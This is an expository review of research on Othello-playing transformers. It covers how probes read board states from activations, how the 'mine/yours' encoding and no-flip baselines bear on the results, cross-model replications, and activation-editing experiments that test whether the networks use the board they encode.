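# Linear probes, board states and consistency tests in Othello-playing transformers

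## Othello, two networks trained on it, and the question

Othello-GPT is a neural network that takes the moves of an Othello game so far and predicts the next one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two versions, one on random games and one on games between expert players, and gave neither the rules or any picture of the board. They wanted a small, completely understood setting in which to study a question people ask about language models in general, which is whether a program that learns only to continue sequences forms an internal record of what the sequences describe, called a world model, or a long list of correlations that happen to predict well. Othello suits the question because its world is just an eight-by-eight board. A short program can work out the exact position from the moves, so researchers can compare the network with the truth at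 every step.

### How the game works

Two players, Black and White, use discs with one black and one white face. The game starts with four discs on the central squares, two of each colour on opposite diagonals, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that it outflanks at least one opposing disc. A disc outflanks an unbroken line of opposing discs, across, down or diagonally, when it sits at one end of the line and another disc of the mover's colour sits at the other. All the discs that the new disc outflanks, in every direction, must turn over to the mover's colour. A player who can outflank a disc must move, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, sometimes before the board is full, and the player with more discs wins.

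In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sort illegal moves into three types: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without outflanking anything, and playing a move that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn.

The first two moves of a game show why it is hard to follow Othello from a move list. The columns are lettered A to H and the rows are numbered 1 to 8. White starts on D4 and E5, Black starts on D5 and E4, and Black may open on C4, D3, E6 or F5. In the World Othello Federation's sample game, Black chooses C4. The white disc on D4 is now between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White may reply on C3, E3 or C5 and chooses C3. D4 is now on the diagonal between white discs on C3 and E5, so it turns white again. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice in two moves, although neither player moved there. If White had replied on E3, the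 disc on E4 would have turned white and D4 would have stayed black.

Nobody can read the colour of a square off the list of moves, or get it by adding up a fixed contribution from each move, because what a move does to D4 depends on the discs that earlier moves left along the lines through D4. Li and colleagues state formally that the contents of a square are in general a nonlinear function of the moves. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, since a disc never leaves the board.

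Conversely, different lists can lead to the same board. For example, Black C4, White C3, Black D3 and Black D3, White C3, Black C4 both end with White on C3 and E5 and Black on D3, C4, D4, E4 and D5. Either way, it is White's turn, White has exactly two legal moves (E3 and C5), and the same sequences of moves can legally follow.

Two terms will keep these things apart. A *history* is the sequence of moves that a network has received so far, and the *board* is the contents of all 64 squares after that history. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a game of this type by a starting board, a rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and a rule that gives the next board once somebody has moved. Since all of these are fixed, each history determines one board, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also notes, while one board may have many histories.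 (The legal moves depend on whose turn it is as well. The number of discs settles that too, except in games where somebody has forfeited a turn.)

### From moves to numbers

Li and colleagues treat a game as a sentence of at most 60 tokens. The vocabulary also has 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, where nobody can play. The tokens don't record which player moved, and there is no token for a pass. When White has to pass, two black moves appear in a row, and the pass can be inferred only from the board position. Chawla and colleagues, who later trained networks of the same size on Othello and variants of it, included an explicit pass among the moves.

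The network is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first replaces each token with a vector of 512 numbers. These vectors start out random, so nothing about them marks C4 as a neighbour of D4, and the network has to learn any geometry it uses from the games. The resulting row of vectors, one for each *position* in the history, passes through eight *layers*. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, describe a layer as two additions to each vector. First, eight attention heads each collect information from the vectors at other positions and add it to the current one. Then a small feed-forward network computes something from the vector at that position alone and adds the result. A mask blocks information from later positions, so the vector at position 20 can depend only on the first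 twenty moves.

After the last layer, a linear step gives each of the 60 tokens a score, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. The vectors that the layers produce are the network's *activations*. For a history of 30 moves, they form a grid of eight layers by 30 positions, with 512 numbers in each cell. Cao and colleagues report that the network has 25.3 million adjustable parameters and takes at most 59 tokens as input, enough to predict the sixtieth move.

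A person following a game from a move list would update the board after each move. Othello-GPT cannot do this through a long game. Nanda and colleagues point out that it would need a layer for each move, and it has eight layers for up to sixty moves. If the network does compute a board, it must do so in a more parallel way.

### Two sets of games

Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the network assigns to the actual next move. Li and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture, each on a different collection of games.

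The first network, the *championship network*, was trained on games from two online archives of expert play. The archives supplied 7,605 and 132,921 games, about 140,000 in all, which were split at random into 80% for training and 20% for validation, leaving roughly 112,000 for training. The second, the *synthetic network*, was trained on 20 million generated games of random legal moves, close to 180 times as many, with a further 3.8 million for validation.

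The papers differ on how the random games were generated. Li and colleagues describe sampling uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which are complete games. Nanda and colleagues and Cao and colleagues describe choosing uniformly among the legal moves at each turn. These give different distributions, because sampling uniformly over complete games favours moves that leave more games open. The second description is probably right, because under it the best possible prediction is an even split over the legal moves, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network learns this.

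The best possible prediction for the championship network is instead how often experts choose each move in a given situation. Experts avoid most legal moves most of the time, so the network could represent the rules exactly and still give a legal blunder a probability near zero. Low probability on a legal move is therefore a clear error in the synthetic network but may not be one in the championship network.

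### How often the predictions are legal

At every step of every validation game, Li and colleagues checked whether the move to which the network gave the highest probability was legal. This top move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic network, 5.17% for the championship network, and 93.29% for a network with random, untrained parameters. At these rates, the championship network's top move is illegal about three times in a sixty-move game, and the synthetic network's about once in 170 games.

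The top move is a forgiving thing to check, since it ignores where the rest of the probability goes. Two later measurements fill the gap for networks trained on random games. Chawla and colleagues score a network by

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U),

where P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the network's, U spreads probability evenly over every move in the game's vocabulary, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A perfect network scores 1 and blind guessing scores 0. Their network for ordinary Othello scored 0.995. Cao and colleagues instead added up the probability that the synthetic network gives to illegal moves over 1,000 games. It stays low for most of the game and climbs towards the end, reaching 7.1% at move 58. So the synthetic network's predictions are very good without being perfect, and they are at their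 worst late in the game.

To test whether the network had simply stored its training games, Li and colleagues trained a fresh one on data that left out a quarter of the game tree. Black has four possible opening moves, which in their labelling are C5, D6, E3 and F4 (their starting position is the mirror image of the federation's). None of the 20 million random games in the new training set opened with C5. The new network's top move was illegal 0.02% of the time. Even if all those errors fell in games that opened with C5, the error rate in those games would be under 0.1%.

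This rules out pure memorization of sequences. A network that worked by matching the current history against stored ones would find no match in a game that opens on C5, because every stored history begins with a different move. It would have to guess, and most guesses would be illegal.

The test supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to, though. Li and colleagues note that boards from the missing quarter may still occur in training, since different move sequences can lead to the same board. In the example above, removing every game that opens on C4 removes the history C4, C3, D3, but not D3, C3, C4, which leads to the same board. The test also doesn't rule out a collection of local rules of thumb, about which recent moves make which squares playable, that carry over from one opening to another. It covers only random games, and Li and colleagues report no comparable test for the championship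 network, which had far fewer games to train on and so more to gain from memorizing them.

### Two findings and two networks

To find out what the network computes to make its predictions, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. The probes recovered the board with few errors. Nanda and colleagues then showed that a *linear probe*, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations, is enough if it classifies discs as the mover's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Many readers took this as proof that the network had learned from move lists alone to keep track of a board it had never received.

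*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines behaviour rather than activations. If two move histories reach the same board, the same *continuations* (sequences of further moves) are legal after both, so a network that has recovered the game should accept the same continuations after both. One Othello-GPT tested this way almost never did.

The two findings come mainly from different networks, which helps explain why they seem to contradict each other. One is that the board is represented inside the network, and the other is that the network treats one board as two different states. Nanda and colleagues studied only the synthetic network. When Vafa and colleagues ran their consistency test, the championship network failed and the synthetic network passed. Li and colleagues, however, probed both networks, and their probes recovered the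 board less accurately from the championship network.

The two networks share a name, which makes their differences easy to miss. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) contrasts early findings of coherent board features in "OthelloGPT" with later, more pessimistic evidence that its world model is fragile, and uses the one name throughout. Cao and colleagues distinguish the networks, but they conclude from the contrast that legality and board decoding "can both be near-perfect" in a model that is probably memorising. The championship network is weak evidence for that, because one in nineteen of its top moves is illegal and its probes are less accurate than the other network's. Vafa and colleagues write that the older measures show the two networks performing similarly, which is hard to reconcile with top-move error rates that differ by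 a factor of about five hundred.

Researchers disagree about what counts as success. Chawla and colleagues define a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. By that definition, an accurate probe is close to proof. Vafa and colleagues say that a network has recovered a world when the sequences it accepts are exactly the legal ones, whatever its activations look like. A network could in principle meet either standard without meeting the other, and it is hard to tell from Othello alone how often that happens. The two networks have the same architecture, but their training data differ both in the number of games and in how the players chose their moves, so comparing them cannot isolate which difference made one consistent and the other not.

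## Decodability: reading the board from the network's activations

The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board internally comes from probes, small classifiers trained to predict the contents of squares from the network's activations while its parameters stay fixed. When a probe succeeds, the activations must contain the information, but the probe may have done some of the computation needed to extract it. Most disputes about probes concern how much the probe contributes.

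### How a probe works

Take one layer of the network, one position in a history and one square. The activations there are a vector x of 512 numbers. The linear probe that Li and colleagues trained computes

p(x) = softmax(Wx),

where W is a grid of 3 × 512 adjustable weights. Wx is a list of three scores, one for each label the square can have (empty, black or white), and each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The probe's prediction is the label with the highest probability. In geometric terms, each row of W is a direction in the space of activations, and a score measures how far x points along it.

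To train the probe, researchers run the network on many games, compute the true board after every history with a short program, and adjust W to raise the probability of the true label. Every square and every layer gets its own W. Li and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs of activations and labels and scored the probe on the other 20% by its error rate, the share of squares it labelled wrongly. They also trained a two-layer probe,

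p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)),

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. That one extra step lets the probe compute things that no weighted sum can, such as whether two features agree.

The simplest baseline for a probe's error rate is a probe that always predicts "empty". Li and colleagues put this baseline's error rate at 52.95% in their main text and at 47% in a footnote. The main text must be right, because an average of about 30 of the 64 squares are empty over a whole game, so "empty" is correct about 47% of the time and wrong about 53%.

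*Decodability* depends on the activations (from a given network and layer, on a given kind of game), the target (a way of labelling the squares) and the class of probes. A claim that the board is decodable is incomplete unless it specifies all three. The class of probes matters most. Each move history determines one board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from the list of moves alone, and no network can add information about the board that the moves lack. A probe can show that the network has put this information into a form that a simple function can read.

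### Black, white and empty

Li and colleagues' linear probes on the synthetic network had their lowest error rate, 20.4%, after the third layer. On a randomly initialized network, the same kind of probe had error rates between 26.7% and 28.9%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the synthetic network had an internal board, the board did not have a simple linear form.

The untrained network's error rate is close to that of a probe that can tell only which squares are occupied. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the 53% of squares that hold discs, an error rate of about 26.5%. Even a random network passes on enough information about the moves it received to distinguish occupied squares from empty ones. Colour is harder to decode, and by this measure the trained network's linear probe had picked up only a little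 about it.

The two-layer probe did far better. Its error rate on the synthetic network was 11.3% after the first layer and fell at every layer to 1.7% after the seventh, before rising to 4.6% after the eighth. On the untrained network it stayed between 25.4% and 26.4%, barely better than the coin-toss figure. This control addresses the most obvious objection to a flexible probe, that it might learn to work out the flips by itself from a record of the moves, because the probe had the same chance to do so on the untrained network.

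The control does not rule out that the trained network holds simpler features that together determine a disc's colour, and that the two-layer probe does the last step of combining them, which turned out to be the case.

### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues returned to the synthetic network with linear probes and changed the target, labelling each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

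Because the players alternate, a disc's colour can change while its "mine" or "yours" label stays the same, and vice versa. In the opening from the federation's sample game, Black plays C4 and White replies on C3. After Black's move, D4 and E4 are both black and it is White's turn, so both are "yours". White's reply turns D4 white and leaves E4 black. It is now Black's turn, so D4 is still "yours" and E4 has become "mine".

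This defeats a linear probe for an algebraic reason. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then c = s × m, where +1 is black and −1 is white.

Suppose that the activations hold m and s, each along its own direction. A linear probe for colour has to find numbers a, b and d such that am + bs + d is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The disc is black when m and s are both +1 or both −1, which requires

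a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0.

Adding these gives d > 0. The disc is white when m and s differ, which requires

a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0.

Adding these gives d < 0, so no such numbers exist. When a linear probe is trained on both black's and white's turns, the direction for "mine" means black at one position and white at the next, and the two cancel out.

A two-layer probe can compute c with two hidden units, because c = |m + s| − 1, which is +1 when m and s agree and −1 when they differ, and |m + s| = ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s). So if a network stored only whose turn it was and which squares held the current player's and the opponent's discs, a linear probe would fail on colour and a two-layer probe would succeed, as Li and colleagues found.

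The mine/yours coding also suits the task. If a move is legal for Black on some board, it is legal for White on the same board with the colours swapped, so a network that records discs relative to the player to move can use one set of weights for both players.

Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer on up to 3.5 million games and tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games. The probes converged after about 100,000 training samples. The table compares their error rates with those of Li and colleagues.

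| Error rate (%) after layer | Linear, black/white, untrained network (Li) | Linear, black/white, synthetic network (Li) | Two-layer, black/white, synthetic network (Li) | Linear, mine/yours, synthetic network (Nanda) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
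| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The values in the last column, expressed as accuracies, are 90.9%, 94.8%, 97.2%, 98.3%, 99.0%, 99.4%, 99.6% and 99.5%. With the right labels, the linear probe is more accurate than the nonlinear one at every layer.

The table starts the mine/yours figures after the first layer, which is almost certainly correct even though Nanda and colleagues number their columns from 0 to 7 and define column 0 as the vector that enters the first layer. That vector depends only on the latest move and its place in the game, and their probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones there just 76.8% of the time. A probe that classified squares as mine, yours or empty with 90.9% accuracy would have to tell empty from occupied at least that often.

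Their untrained baseline is odd as well. They report an accuracy of 34% to 37% for a linear probe on a random network, which is roughly what random guessing among three labels would score and worse than always predicting "empty". A properly trained probe should do at least as well as a constant guess. Li and colleagues' untrained network, at about 73%, is the better comparison, although they used black/white labels. Their two-layer results also provide evidence about mine/yours labels. If those labels had been linearly readable in the untrained network, the two-layer probe could have converted them to colours by the calculation above, and its error rate would not have stayed at 25%.

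Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. Because few squares flip on any one move, they evaluated it with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged squares that had flipped with the share of flipped squares that the probe flagged. The score rose from 75 at their first measuring point to 97 at the sixth.

They conclude that whether a network's encoding counts as linear depends on what the researcher looks for. Suppose a neuron in a model of physics had an activation equal to the squared distance between two objects. One researcher might call that a nonlinear representation of distance, and another might call it a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation. Li and colleagues looked for colour, which seemed like the obvious choice, and got a misleading negative result.

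### How much of the board comes free

An accuracy of 99% sounds close to perfect and 75% sounds mediocre, but both depend on how much a probe could score without any real tracking of the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a *floor*, which is what some declared set of simple inputs already predicts, and a *ceiling*, which is what the full input can predict. The gap between them is the *headroom*. If a probe has accuracy A, the floor is F and the ceiling is 1, the probe recovers

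U = (A − F) / (1 − F)

of the headroom. For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board.

Garg built three baselines that did not calculate flips. The first used only the move number and the square's location. The second added whether anyone had played on the square in the last four moves, which player, and how far that move was from the latest one. The third added whether anyone had ever played there, who, and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped. Garg then used the same 1,000 random games to train ordinary classifiers on these features and probes on the synthetic network's activations.

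| Accuracy | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Move number and location | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Plus who played on each square, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| More flexible probe on activations | 0.892 | 0.985 |

Four-fifths of the board labels can be predicted correctly without computing any flips, and most of these are for empty squares. On occupied squares, the most informed baseline that ignores flips predicts the colour correctly 64% of the time.

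The linear probe for black and white scores below this floor, with U at about −0.3. Li and colleagues' own linear probe, with an accuracy of 79.6% at best, barely reaches it. The linear black/white results are therefore no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for mine and yours, however, recovers 92% of the headroom. Since the floor already includes everything about who placed which disc, that gain can only come from information about flips.

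A probe could fall below the floor even if the activations contained new information, because the network might have discarded some of the details that the floor relies on. Garg checked for this by comparing a linear probe on the no-flip features alone with one on both the features and the activations. Adding the activations changed the accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767 for black and white, and from 0.808 to 0.989 for mine and yours.

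The flexible black/white probe's accuracy of 0.892 recovers 45% of the headroom, but that figure probably reflects the small training set more than anything about the network. Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square and says that the accuracies are therefore lower bounds. Li and colleagues' two-layer probe was right 98.3% of the time after layer seven, which recovers about 91% of the headroom by the same formula, much the same as the linear mine/yours probe.

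A floor also depends on the features used to compute it. Garg points out that features that approximate flips, for example by guessing that a disc between two recent enemy moves has probably been flipped, would raise the floor and lower U. The 92% measures what the network adds to a record of who played where. The comparison cannot show whether the network adds an exact calculation of the board or a good set of approximations.

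A baseline can score so high that it leaves very little of a probe's accuracy to explain. Garg applied the same method to earlier probes that read a user's age from a chat model's activations with 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation also scored 98%. The choice of which pieces to count can also change a score. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tested sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to break activations down into a few directions at a time. After the first layer of a chess network, these directions allowed almost no reconstruction of the board, with an F1 score of 0.01. When the count included pieces still on their starting squares, the score rose to 0.52, because early in a game one can mostly fill in the board from how far along the game is. With the same change, the linear probe's score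 on the chess network rose only from 0.98 to 0.99.

### Linear readout and linear representation

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) raises a more basic doubt. If a random network is wide enough, some weighted sum of its outputs will approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the input as closely as one likes. In the limit of infinite width, a linear probe can therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

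They demonstrated this with a simulation in which two hidden numbers determine the input. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network once it had about 100 hidden units, just as it did from a trained one. To distinguish trained from untrained networks, they define a *linear world model* more strictly, requiring the hidden variables to account linearly for most of the variation in the activations, not just to be decodable from them. In one of their three tests, they predict the activations from the hidden variables, the reverse of what a probe does. With 1,024 hidden units, the hidden variables explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without the penalty, and around 20% in an untrained one. In the other two tests, they check whether the directions of greatest variation line up with the hidden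 variables, and whether a probe still works on inputs of a different kind from those it trained on.

The first part of this worry does not seem to apply to Othello. The colour of a square is not a smooth function of the moves, because a single move can flip a whole line of discs. Li and colleagues' untrained network had 512 numbers per position, but neither kind of probe did much better than the coin-toss figure. A network of this size therefore does not make the board decodable without training.

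A probe accuracy of 99.6% does not show whether an Othello network meets the stricter definition, because the board could still take up either a large or a small share of the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues ran their tests on simulations and vision models, but not on Othello networks. The vision models fell between the untrained and the fully linear cases. A low score for an Othello network would mean that its activations contained a great deal besides the board, but the board could still be important. Kutluozen and colleagues note that a network could encode a variable faithfully along a curve and still fail their tests, and later layers could rely on a direction with little variance.

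### From single squares to whole boards

These accuracies are averages over squares. Whether a move is legal in Othello depends on lines of squares, so one wrong disc can make a legal move look illegal. It therefore matters how often a probe gets the entire board right.

Garg's more flexible mine/yours probe classified 98.5% of squares correctly. If errors on different squares were independent, it would get all 64 right about 38% of the time (0.985⁶⁴). At 99.6%, the accuracy for the best layer in Nanda and colleagues' table, the figure would be about 77%.

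Probe errors are unlikely to be independent. A single move can flip several discs along a line, so a mistake about one move can put several squares wrong together. Nanda and colleagues also found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game, so errors are concentrated on late boards. For example, if a probe made no mistakes on half of all boards and was right on 97% of squares on the other half, with independent errors, its average would still be 98.5%, but it would get about 57% of whole boards right.

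Average per-square accuracy limits the share of entirely correct boards, even without assuming that errors are independent. At 98.5% per square, a board has 0.96 wrong squares on average. If every error were on a different board, 96% of boards would contain one and only 4% would be entirely correct. If the errors were concentrated on as few boards as possible, 98.5% would be entirely correct, so an average of 98.5% puts almost no constraint on the share of correct boards. At 99.6%, a board has about 0.26 wrong squares on average, and at least roughly three-quarters of boards must be entirely correct, however the errors are distributed.

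Nanda and colleagues come closest to measuring this directly. For each history, they applied their probes at every layer and found the earliest layer at which all 64 predictions were correct. Their chart of the results gives no overall number, but it includes the share of boards that the probes did not decode perfectly at any layer. That share grows as the game nears its end. Counting a board as correct if the probes decode it at any layer is also generous, since the successful layer can differ between histories. They leave open whether the network has trouble computing late boards or needs them less, since simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves once few squares are empty.

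### A replication on seven language models

Probes are often suspected of finding what their designers want to find. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) aimed to test the claim about Othello without them. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on the games of Li and colleagues. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal top move less than 0.1% of the time. This result is a useful replication because it shows that learning to predict legal moves does not depend on one architecture.

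Yuan and Søgaard's evidence about internal representations is harder to interpret. They gave pairs of models the same games and fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's. The score was the average cosine similarity after the mapping, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The supervised version of the procedure received matching steps from 1,000 games, while the unsupervised version had to find the correspondence without matched pairs. Scores ranged from 69% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learn similar features of the board, and they call this stronger evidence than the probes gave.

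This calculation doesn't use the true board. Two models could align because both track the board, or because both encode the same moves, move number and prediction patterns. The alignment results include no untrained models, so they don't show how much of the similarity comes from the shared input alone.

Yuan and Søgaard also aligned their less accurate models, which had trained on only 20,000 games and whose top move on random games was illegal 24% to 38% of the time. The best match, 97.2%, was between BART and Mistral, both of which predicted illegal moves about a third of the time. Such close agreement between models this unreliable can't be good evidence that they know the board. For the same pair, the supervised version scored only 79.1%, 18 points lower despite having more information, which suggests that the score measures something other than agreement about the state of the game.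 The paper's abstract claims "up to 99% accuracy" for the unsupervised method, but the alignment results are similarities rather than accuracies, and none of them is that high.

Yuan and Søgaard also looked at which squares had similar vectors in two of their best models. In their examples, the square whose vector was closest to that of the model's top choice was next to it on the board. This bears on whether the models have learned which squares are neighbours, but not on whether they keep track of what is on them.

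### What an accurate probe establishes

In the later layers of the synthetic network, a linear probe with three fixed directions per square gives the right mine/yours/empty label more than 99% of the time on random games. Comparisons with the no-flip floor and the untrained network show that this accuracy requires computing flips, or something very close to it, and that the network learned to do so in training. Linearity matters because the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can read the labels as easily as a linear probe can.

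A probe only finds a correlation between activations and squares, so it doesn't show whether the next layer reads the board from those activations. Researchers can test that by editing the activations and checking whether the predictions change. The accuracy figures also apply only to the kind of game the probe was trained and scored on, and the probe could still get several squares wrong on some late-game boards.

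A failed probe is less informative than a successful one, because it is evidence only about the labels and class of probe tested. Li and colleagues' linear probe failed on a network in which a linear probe with different labels later succeeded.

An accurate probe also does not detect anything in the activations outside its own directions. The move sequences C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4 lead to the same board, so a perfect probe would give the same 64 labels after both. The activations could still differ in other directions, and later layers could turn that difference into different predictions of the legal next moves.

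## Use: whether and how the network acts on the board it encodes

Researchers test whether the later layers use the board that a probe can read by changing the encoded board partway through the computation and checking the predicted moves. If the moves change to match the edited board, the network makes *causal use* of the encoded board.

### What a successful edit has to do

After the moves C4, C3, D3, White has discs on C3 and E5 and may play E3 or C5. A researcher could alter the activations until a probe reads E5 as black and every other square as before. On the altered board, White's only disc is on C3. E3 and C5 are still legal, along the row and column from C3, and F6 becomes legal because the diagonal from C3 to F6 now crosses only black discs, on D4 and E5. If the later layers rely on the encoded board, the network should now spread its probability over E3, C5 and F6. If they don't,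 it should keep predicting E3 and C5.

Li and colleagues scored this by counting the legal moves on the altered board and taking that many of the network's most probable moves. The score is the number of illegal moves among them plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The altered board in the example has three legal moves. A network unaffected by the edit would rank E3 and C5 first and probably some illegal square third, giving a score of two, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out.

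Errors always come in pairs like this because the two sets of moves have the same size, so an average of 0.12 errors per case means that at most 6% of cases contained any error. Changing one disc usually changes the legal moves only slightly, so the score should also be compared with a *null baseline*, the number of errors when nobody edits anything. In the test cases of Li and colleagues, the legal moves before and after the change differed by 2.12 squares on average.

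### Editing through a nonlinear probe

Li and colleagues ran the training of a probe in reverse. They held the weights of their two-layer probe fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the board they wanted, B′. Each step of the adjustment is

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where x is the vector at the latest position in the history, p(x) is the probe's output, and α sets the size of the step. L is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives a low probability to the labels in B′. The derivative points in the direction that raises L fastest, so subtracting it moves the probe's reading towards B′.

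Changing the vector once, after one layer, is unlikely to work. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped C4 after the fifth layer, but the probe on the next layer's output gave the original colour again, because the later layers had drawn on vectors that still reflected the original board. They therefore edited the vector after a chosen starting layer and again after every later layer. After several edits the network stopped restoring the old colour. Starting after the fourth layer, which gives five edits, worked best. They explain that starting earlier disturbs vectors that don't yet encode the board reliably, and starting later leaves too few layers to work out the new legal moves.

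They tested the method on 1,000 altered boards that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it could not. The average number of errors fell from a null baseline of 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. The unreachable boards are the harder test because nothing like them occurred in training, so a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow familiar games would have little basis for predicting moves on them.

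An edit aimed at one square may also disturb the other 63. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changes to the probe's reading of those squares, but it did not clearly help. In the same set-up, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, with no clear trend across penalty strengths.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines a world model in terms of a cut through the whole computation, meaning a set of activations through which everything must pass to reach the output. Editing one position at several layers does not replace all the activations in such a cut, because the vectors at earlier positions stay the same. The paper compares the running vector to scratch paper on which many layers write parts of the board while others read them, so controlling the board may take edits at several layers even if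 reading it takes only one. This account is reasonable, but it also means that the network can recover a disc's true colour from outside the edited vector.

The error counts appear to come from the synthetic network alone. Li and colleagues also drew *latent saliency maps* for both networks by changing the encoded contents of each square in turn and recording how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the synthetic network, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move would flip several discs in a line, only the disc nearest the move stood out. This fits the rules, because the line would no longer justify the move if that disc belonged to the mover. If a later disc did, the move would still flip the discs before it. In the championship network, many other squares also mattered, which Li and colleagues attributed to expert strategy.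 The maps show that editing the encoded board changes the championship network's output, but they are examples and don't measure how often the output changes correctly.

### Adding a direction

Nanda and colleagues had a linear probe, so they could edit the board much more simply. To turn a square from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of w, the probe's "mine" direction for that square, to the vector at every layer:

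x′ = x + αw.

This is a stricter test than the gradient method because it uses the same direction for every history, and the researchers fitted that direction to read the board without using the network's predictions. Gradient descent can search for a different change to all 512 numbers for each history, so it might find one that changes the probe's reading and the network's output together in a way the network does not normally use.

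They used the scoring method of Li and colleagues on 1,000 cases and added a new kind of edit, erasing a disc. A board has k + 4 discs after k moves, so a board with a disc erased never has the right number of discs for the moves played. The table gives the average number of errors and an upper bound on the share of cases with any error.

| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors after edit | Cases with an error, at most |
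|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, reachable boards (Li) | 2.68 | 0.12 | 6% |
| Gradient, unreachable boards (Li) | 2.59 | 0.06 | 3% |
| Direction, flipping a disc (Nanda) | 2.72 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Direction, erasing a disc (Nanda) | 2.73 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Direction, second half of the game (Nanda) | 1.99 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Subtracting the "flipped" direction (Nanda) | 1.69 | 0.49 | 24% |

The last row uses the probe for discs that the latest move has flipped. Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for a square whose disc had just flipped, to see whether the network would then predict moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. This worked much less reliably than editing the encoded board directly. The feature does affect the network's output, but it is most likely only one of several sources the network uses for a disc's colour.

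Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers persists in the running vector, or that the network repairs itself after an edit, which other researchers have seen in language models.

### When a readable board resists editing

Successful edits add to what the probes show because some readable boards are not easy to edit. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu in which decoding was accurate but edits were ineffective, both in the late layers of Othello networks and in shallow networks. The late-layer result fits Li and colleagues' explanation that an edit needs some computation after it to have any effect. In a shallow network, the board may become readable only when there is hardly any computation left to use it.

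Brodjian and colleagues then trained networks on ordinary Othello and three simpler variants, keeping the architecture and training fixed. In the first variant, a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour, including diagonally. Outflanked discs still flip, but only 0.27 flip per move, compared with 2.2 in the ordinary game. The second keeps the ordinary rule for placing discs but removes flipping, so every game fills the same chequerboard in a different order. The third makes both changes. They flipped one disc in the encoded board after 20 moves and compared the network's prediction with the legal moves in that variant.

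Probes decoded the board well in all the networks, but each simplification of the rules made edits less effective. This is easy to understand where discs never flip, because the board is then just a record of who played where, which a probe can pick up from traces of the moves whether or not the network uses it. The sharp drop in the variant with loose placement and flipping is more surprising, because its legal moves still depend on the colours of all the discs. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a network builds a board it can act on only when predicting well pushes it to compress the move history into one. By that account, ordinary Othello is an unusually favourable case because its discs flip often and its rule for legal moves is strict.

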